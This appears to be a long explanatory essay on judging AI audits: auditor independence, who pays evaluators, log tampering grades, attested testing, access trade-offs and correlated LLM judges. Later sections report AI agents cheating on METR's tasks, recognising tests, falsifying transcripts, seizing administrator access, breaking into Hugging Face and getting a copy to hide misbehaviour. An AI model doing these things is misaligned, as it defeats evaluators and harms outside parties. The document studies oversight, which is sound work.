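- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

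Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at some control plants, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements under both systems.

In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in boiler smoke, but the backchecks found that only 41% were. The auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the backchecks found 19% in that range.

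These figures show that a favourable report was only weak evidence that a plant was within the limit. Of every 100 control plants, 59 were over the limit, but auditors reported only 7 as over it, so they must have passed at least 52 of the 59, or 88%. Even if they passed every plant that was within the limit, a favourable report had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.13, and could raise the probability that a plant was within the limit from 41% to no more than 44%. This calculation treats the backcheck readings as each plant's true pollution level, although pollution varies from day to day. The regulator also considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

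Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and raised reported pollution levels by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution under the new system, so the change did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This complicates the earlier comparison between a strict firm and a lenient one, because a firm's error rates can depend on who hired it for the job. A reader who knows only the firm's general reputation may be using the wrong error rates.

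A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that plants under the new system also polluted less than the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depended on one another. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. Without random assignment, an auditor could still win future work by being known as lenient. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. The researchers do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own in the second year.

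False reporting also continued on a smaller scale. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, but the proportion was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the missing plants hardly changed the results on false compliance.

The main objection to applying the experiment elsewhere is that backchecks were unusually easy. A second team could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and measure the same pollutants. Few claims about the safety of an AI system have such a clear standard of accuracy, so it would be harder to pay auditors of AI systems for accuracy. The researchers caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors or countries.

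### Opinion shopping in credit ratings

Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor or rating agency that will give the desired opinion. It is a risk with credit ratings because the company that issues a bond often pays for the rating that investors rely on.

Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Since both agencies rated the same companies, differences between companies alone cannot explain the gap.

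But unlike in Gujarat, nobody assigned companies to agencies at random. The companies that bring an agency the most business may also be large and complicated, and honest analysts disagree more about such companies. The result also concerns the pressure that payment puts on an agency, not how often companies collect several opinions and discard the unwelcome ones.

Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside a single credit rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt) more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Differences between agencies can't explain this result, but the two teams may have differed in skill or information as well as in commercial pressure.

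In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An agency then keeps its fee even if the issuer dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond elsewhere. In financial auditing, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

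An auditor may stand to lose more than the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

### Who selects and pays AI evaluators

A Gujarat plant could choose its auditor, but it had to submit a report. Most outside evaluation of frontier AI has been voluntary, so the developer can also decide whether there is a report. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum describe engaging outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge which times and depths those are.

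Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, evaluators typically worked under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. Philanthropists and the developers provided most of the money. Some developers named their evaluators, while Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without saying who did them. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that conduct evaluations, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would gain from a larger market for audits, but their staff also know what is in contracts that outsiders cannot read.

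OpenAI has published more about its terms than most developers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to report favourably, but an evaluator may still worry about losing future contracts. Brundage and colleagues think access creates a similar pressure, because an evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get to test its next model. Even an evaluator who refuses payment would have this worry.

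One of the OpenAI contracts excerpted in the same document lets an evaluator use its results for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the work and approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the evaluator's work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date. An evaluator who finds a fault in an early version may therefore be unable to publish the finding without permission, even after OpenAI releases a later version.

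Another excerpt is less restrictive. It exempts results that researchers obtain from a publicly released version, and it lifts confidentiality from most other information after two years, except trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that came out after such a review. These examples show that OpenAI has approved some reports, but not how often it refused approval or how much the drafts changed.

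Readers who rely on the developer's own account also see only the findings it chose to include. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it reports outside evaluators' findings in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models, "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant. OpenAI has also tried to influence how outsiders test. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it published, recommends ways to design evaluations and expresses the hope that these will inform emerging standards. OpenAI knows its models better than any outsider, but it also benefits if the standard tests are easy to pass.

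Many published audits of AI systems have no outside auditor to select. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters used an internal approach. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. The review covers only this type of audit, its searches ended in late 2024, and about two-thirds of its documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Its findings are still a good reason to check that an "AI audit" involved anybody from outside the company.

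Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, a common standard for evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND and other organisations founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their payment should not depend on results. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts to make it harder for developers to shop for favourable auditors.

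Financial dependence will be hard to avoid. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to the auditor's independence. There are so few frontier developers that every client of a specialist evaluator could easily exceed that share. Brundage and colleagues therefore discuss funding audits through insurers, a regulator's fund, or an industry-wide levy. The last two resemble Gujarat's central fund. They recommend no particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat results also suggest that changing who pays may not be enough if developers still choose their auditors and nobody checks the auditors' work.

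### Why developers want control over release

Developers have serious reasons for reviewing reports before publication. A detailed account of how an evaluator got round a model's safeguards could help others do the same. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, partly to protect training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Privacy law and export controls can restrict what a developer may share. Evaluators also make mistakes, and the developer may be the only one able to spot them before publication.

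Testing can be dangerous. In an account of outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models, OpenAI says that a misconfigured testing environment let models reach the public internet. The company promised to review its own approach. Such incidents give a developer good reason to require strict security from its evaluators, and they may reduce the number of evaluators it will admit.

These reasons justify a developer withholding some details, but not the verdict. Brundage and colleagues accept that some information must stay secret, but think legitimate secrecy falls far short of explaining all the current gaps in reporting. They argue that readers need to know who carried out an assessment, when, why and how, even if its detailed scope remains confidential. They also want companies to have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions.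 A contract could do this by letting the developer remove secrets and dispute facts, while letting the auditor publish the verdict and note any unresolved disagreement.

An outsider can also check what a report leaves out. In one case that Brundage and colleagues describe, METR read a developer's unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. When outside experts reviewed OpenAI's risk testing for its gpt-oss models, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could see some of the criticism as well as the result, although OpenAI wrote the record itself.

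Other industries combine secrecy with outside scrutiny. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work on monitored devices at the developer's premises.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed third-party evaluators. Evaluators inside a company could examine sensitive material without taking it away, which would answer much of the security argument. They might also see problems that a visitor with three weeks and a test interface would miss. But embedding does not by itself settle who chooses the evaluators, who can dismiss them, or whether they can publish without the company's approval. If the company keeps all these powers, a favourable statement from an embedded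 evaluator could be as selective as any other. A reader could at least ask the evaluator how many outside audits the company had begun and how many reports the company had released, since neither number would reveal anything about how the model works.

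## Checking the logs, access and tests on which the auditor relied

An auditor can be wrong about a system even if the developer did not choose the auditor and all the auditor's reports become public. The auditor depends on records and access that usually come from the developer, and a report based only on logs can't be stronger evidence than those logs. A reader therefore has to ask who could have altered the records, what they cover, what the developer let the auditor do, and whether the system behaves in use as it did in tests.

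### Who could have altered the record

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade the evidence behind an audit from 0 to 3, according to who could have tampered with it unnoticed. They write about AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision, but the grades apply equally well to a chatbot's logs.

Grade 0 is the system's own account of what it did. If a purchasing agent writes a monthly statement about the suspicious invoices it found, nobody can tell from the statement which invoices it left out.

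Grade 1 is a provider's log. The company that runs the agent automatically records what the agent does, so the agent no longer controls the record. But the company's staff, or whoever runs its servers, can still edit the log without leaving a trace.

Grade 2 is a signed log with an outside witness. Software computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the entry. It combines these into one hash for the whole log and sends that to the witness. If someone later deletes or rewrites an entry, the log no longer matches the hash the witness holds. The protection starts only when the witness receives the hash, so a provider that sends one a month has up to a month to change entries first. The provider could also invent entries from the start, and the log would still match the hash.

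Grade 3 is a record made in attested hardware. A protected area of the processor runs the logging code and signs a statement of which code it ran, using a key that the provider can't extract. The provider therefore can't present invented entries as the output of that code.

| Tampering | System's own account | Provider's log | Signed and witnessed log | Record from attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
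| The system alters its own record | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| The operator, host or provider rewrites the record later | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable |
| The provider invents entries before logging them | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable |
| Someone compromises the protected hardware | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record that the audit's conclusion depends on. If nine of an auditor's ten main records come from attested hardware and the other is an email from the developer, the evidence gets grade 0 or 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander combine this grade with two others into an overall grade of independence.

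Protecting logs from tampering can restore only the evidential value that tampering removed. In the worked chain, 95% of good systems and 30% of bad ones had clean logs, a likelihood ratio of 3.17. If a quarter of the developers whose logs show a breach deleted the entry, about 96% of good systems and 47.5% of bad ones would appear to have clean logs, and the ratio would fall to 2.03. A witnessed log would bring the ratio back to 3.17 but no higher, because 30% of bad systems have clean logs even without tampering.

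### Running the tests in attested hardware

Developers often refuse to hand over a model, and auditors have good reason not to hand over their tests, since a developer could train the model to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that needs neither side to trust the other. It works as follows:

1. A protected machine starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that links the key to the software.
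2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. They then encrypt the model and the tests so that only the protected machine can read them.
3. The machine runs the tests and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes this in a public log.
4. When customers later use the model in another protected machine, they get a signed statement with each answer, showing that it came from the model with that audit result.

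This would settle whether the auditor tested the model the customer is using, which a certificate usually leaves open. It would also prevent honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

The prototype ran a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's protected machines, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an equal number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models. The protected machine was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU, and it was about 110 times slower, at 1.84 tokens a second against 202. A test that needs a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 on the protected machine, compared with an hour and a half and $1.20 on the GPU.

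Most of this cost comes from using an ordinary processor, and the protection only roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with similar protection could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built that version.

The model also had to be compressed to fit into the machine. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The machine can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so a customer who uses the full model relies on an audit of a slightly different one.

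Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would let each reader choose which vendor to trust, but a weakness in any one vendor's hardware could then expose the model or the tests. The signed statement proves only that these tests gave this result, not that the tests were hard enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit is irrelevant, however well attested it is.

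### What the record covers

An authentic record can still leave out most of what matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because the software might not have read the whole page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. The hash of such a reading is correct, and the company could sign it and have it witnessed, but the hash covers only the beginning of the page.

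They therefore want every important record to carry a declared scope, which states three things:

- whether the observation finished,
- which population the record comes from,
- what the record leaves out, and why.

If a record has no declared scope, the auditor may draw conclusions from it only about what it contains. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep scope separate from the grades because the two vary independently. Someone can tamper with a complete record, and a partial one can come from attested hardware.

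A gap in a log can hide enough failures to make a claim false. Suppose the claim is that a chatbot discloses another customer's data in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, and a witnessed log of every conversation on the developer's website contains no leaks. The website accounts for 80% of conversations, and the other 20% take place in a phone app that keeps no log. If the app leaks data in one in 20,000 conversations, the chatbot as a whole leaks in one in 100,000, and the claim is false. Even a billion leak-free conversations in the website log would not rule this out, because none of them took place in the app.

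A far smaller log might be better evidence. If the developer picks 300,000 conversations at random from the website and the app together, and none contains a leak, the reader can be 95% confident that the overall rate is below one in 100,000. So how a conversation got into the log matters more than what share of conversations the log contains. A gap is especially worrying if its cause is connected with the fault, as when logging fails whenever the chatbot crashes.

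The scope of the whole audit can be too narrow in the same way. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and treating the result as if it established the risk from the whole system or organisation. They want frontier audits to include systems that a company uses only internally, since these can do harm without reaching a customer.

### What the developer let the auditor do

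Brundage and colleagues think auditors may need access to a model's internal workings and training, and to the developer's governance records and staff, depending on the audit's scope and level of assurance. Auditors and developers often negotiate how much access the auditor gets, and it would help both to know how much each kind contributes to the audit.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three simulated audits. In each, they trained a small neural network to do the auditor's job and varied three resources:

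- Access: how far into the model the auditor can see. At the lowest level the auditor gets only the model's answers. The next level adds numbers that express its confidence. Further levels add its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that lead to the answer, starting with those closest to the output.
- Data: how many queries or transcripts the auditor has.
- Compute: how large the auditor's network is.

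They then looked for combinations of access and data that gave equally good audits. If an auditor with little access and a lot of data does as well as one with more access and less data, a developer could offer extra data in place of some access, or the reverse.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries to each. With a reasonably large network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor who sees enough of them has little need to look inside the model.

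In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to identify these false responses. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, which is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

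An auditor who saw only the answers scored about 0.5, even with more queries or a larger network. Access to confidence scores raised the score by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer closest to the output added a further 0.06, and the one closest to the input added 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7. If an auditor with access only to answers reports that they all look genuine, that report has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for this kind of deception.

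The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used existing transcripts in which the models had either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. On this task, these average scores show something like an exchange rate.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

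An auditor without access to hidden layers needed 30 times as many transcripts to do nearly as well as one who could see a single layer. Each further layer added at most 0.01, so a developer who refuses to reveal more than one layer may reduce the audit's value only slightly. With 3,000 transcripts, a network 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

The rate also differed between models. Using only the text of the replies, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Extra data could make up for the missing layers only with the Mistral model. A rule about access that suits one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

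These results are a rough guide. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with only five inputs, and the lies came from a benchmark. The exchange-rate charts use the best of 64 runs on the test data, while a real auditor might get one attempt and could not know which run was best. Goyal and colleagues point out, though, that other methods might do better with the same resources. The study is most useful for matching an auditor's access to the claim being checked. Access to outputs may be enough for an auditor estimating how often a chatbot leaks data, but not for one who must establish that the developer's reported outputs are genuine.

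### Whether behaviour in tests carries over to use

Even an auditor with good access may test a different system from the one customers use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, each with its own set of safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated Sol, OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with some restrictions removed. Someone who reads that METR evaluated "GPT-5.6" can't tell which model METR tested or whether its safeguards were on.

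Testing without safeguards can be the right choice. If a model can't carry out a cyberattack when nothing restrains it, it probably can't do so with safeguards in place either. But if the unrestrained model leaks customers' data, that is only weak evidence that a product with a filter meant to stop such leaks would do the same. The reader needs to know whether the difference between the tested version and the product means the result overstates or understates the product's risks.

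A test result can also fail to hold in use because the test covered the wrong situations. Goyal and colleagues tried their lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from the training data, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the detectors did little better or worse than guessing, scoring 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for the Mistral model. More data often made the detectors slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lies, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the old ones. An auditor who accurately reported the 0.99 would badly mislead readers about how well the detector works in use.

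An audited system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose 95% of good systems and 30% of bad ones pass a set of tests. If 40% of the bad systems recognise tests and always behave well in them, and the rest still pass 30% of the time, the share of bad systems that pass rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58%. The likelihood ratio of a pass, good to bad, then falls from 3.17 to 1.64. More tests of the same kind could never raise it above 2.5, because 40% of bad systems would still pass even if the tests caught all the rest and passed every good system.

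METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. Counting how often a model mentions being in a test would be a poor measure of such awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. It would be more informative to compare the model's behaviour in obvious and realistic tests, or to compare tests with records of actual use.

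OpenAI monitors how its staff use its models, and it shared some incidents with METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such faults, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse ones. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned that they had learned to avoid detection.

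Visible faults are evidence against the claim that the model behaves well and evidence for the claim that OpenAI's monitoring works. An absence of visible faults would support the first claim and weaken the second, so this reasoning does not treat every result as good news. METR says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell good behaviour from successful concealment, and a traditional evaluation before release does not provide that access.

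### Three results from one set of runs

METR also tried to measure Sol's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

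| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Any of these figures could appear in an accurate one-line summary of the same runs. On the lowest figure, Sol is about level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest.

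Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a short cut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit for that estimate is more than five years of full-time work. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks may affect how often a model cheats, so a different test might have produced different figures.

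METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable at software and research tasks than other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurements did not establish it, and the evidence for it depends partly on OpenAI's records.

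OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR says the two had an informal understanding that the review was to check for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

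In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about what they could and could not establish.

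OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems.

The investigators checked how complete the records were. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps,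 however, so the set contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A declared scope should include this kind of information, and here the auditor measured it instead of accepting the developer's word.

It was harder to establish that nobody had altered the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that agents had falsified. These were the provider's logs, which should reveal tampering by the system, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades. That holds only if the system can't interfere with the logging, and some of these agents could. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but could not rule out subtler ones.

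The investigators also could not rule out changes to the message board. They found no agent that had succeeded in deleting a message, but by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators had no transcripts from that later period. If an outside witness had received hashes of the messages as the agents posted them, anyone could have checked whether the copy was intact.

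The largest gap was in model access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit of its public products would have missed it. OpenAI said it had deactivated this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. Without that access, the investigators could describe what the agents had done, but had much less evidence about what the agents would do elsewhere.

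OpenAI and METR had also agreed on seven questions in advance. These did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. A favourable impression of the report is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

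The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents ran on Sol, one of the models in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception, but was not confident that it would have detected any.

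The investigators could not have finished in six days without help from AI agents, but that help added a step between the transcripts and the people who signed the report. A reader who wants to rely on a particular finding should ask whether any investigator read the original passages or only an AI agent's summary of them.

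## Weighing several reports that draw on the same source

A reader who doubts one report will often look for a second that agrees with it. How much the second report adds depends on whether its auditor looked at anything new.

In the worked chain, a favourable report had a likelihood ratio of 2.147. Suppose the developer gives the same logs to another auditor with the same error rates, who also reports favourably without having seen the first report. Someone who simply counts reports would square 2.147 and get 4.61. But both auditors respond to the logs, so the calculation has to go through them:

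```
Pr(both favourable | S)  = 0.95 × 0.95² + 0.05 × 0.20² = 0.8594
Pr(both favourable | ¬S) = 0.30 × 0.95² + 0.70 × 0.20² = 0.2988
```

The correct ratio is 0.8594 ÷ 0.2988, or 2.88.

| Favourable reports on the same logs | Ratio if the reader multiplies | Correct ratio | Probability if the reader multiplies | Correct probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 68% | 68% |
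| 2 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 82% | 74% |
| 3 | 9.90 | 3.10 | 91% | 76% |
| 5 | 45.6 | 3.16 | 98% | 76% |

Adding more auditors cannot raise the ratio above 3.17, the ratio for the logs themselves. The second report helps only because the first auditor may have misread the logs. If the first auditor never passed logs that showed a breach, the second report would add nothing. Schum and Kadane found the same pattern in the Sacco trial. Pelser testified that he saw Sacco at the scene, while another witness, Wade, said only that he saw a man who looked like Sacco. If Pelser was right, someone who looked like Sacco was there, so Wade's testimony adds evidence only to the extent that Pelser might be wrong.

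The ceiling is an instance of a general theorem that Dietrich and List (2004) prove in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. When jurors all see one body of evidence, as Dietrich and List say they normally do, enlarging the jury brings the probability of a correct majority verdict closer to the probability that this evidence is not misleading. The verdict approaches certainty only under Condorcet's classical jury theorem, which assumes that jurors make their mistakes independently and are right more often than not. In the worked chain, the logs are misleading for 5% of good systems and 30% of bad ones. If half of the systems are good, even an enormous panel of auditors would be right only 82.5% of the time. Dietrich and List add that a jury of any size may be unable to meet some standards of proof.

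### The effective number of opinions

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent opinions a group of n dependent ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of two members of the group. Suppose two auditors are each wrong about 20 systems in 100. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong about 4 of the 100 on average, and ρ is 0. If they always make the same mistakes, they are both wrong about 20, and ρ is 1. If they are both wrong about 12, which is halfway between 4 and 20, ρ is 0.5.

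Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the formula from how much a group's average error varies from case to case. If each of n auditors is wrong with probability p, the variance of that average is p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For m independent auditors, it is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of auditors.

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number is equivalent to more than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for sources that give numerical estimates and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

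The effective number of auditors is a useful warning, but it is not a valid exponent for a likelihood ratio. For bad systems in the worked chain, two auditors' verdicts have a correlation of 0.48, so a very large panel is worth about 2.1 auditors. Raising the likelihood ratio of 2.147 to that power gives almost 5, but the true limit is 3.17.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Developers and auditors increasingly use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. Some take a majority vote among judges from different companies, hoping that their errors will cancel out.

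*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the models acted as judges, reading two sentences and deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets in which 100 people had answered every question, and treated their most common answer as correct. In a fourth test, the judges chose the better of two responses.

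| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94% accuracy. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the rest, since the panel was right only 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented.

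Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Even on the MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes. This responds to the objection that many of the questions are ambiguous, so a judge who disagrees with the human majority may not be wrong.

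Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, increased the panel to 32 judges and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. According to their method section, they used the same three datasets as Kohli and sampled 1,000 questions from each in much the same way, with the same random seed, 42. Their result is therefore not fully independent confirmation of Kohli's. If judges make unusually similar errors on these questions, both studies will have underestimated how independent they are on others.

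Results from other data are therefore more valuable. Li and colleagues also had a different panel of 32 judges rate online comments for toxicity, and that panel had 1.68 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for e-commerce data, estimates that 21 judge configurations had about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

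A panel's effective size also depends on how it is measured. When Li and colleagues compared the 32 judges with the full spread of human answers, rather than only the most common answer, the panel was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by the size of its error and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the diversity of its errors. Anyone who reports a panel's effective size should say which measure they used.

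### Why separate work can fail together

People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have started to experiment with them.

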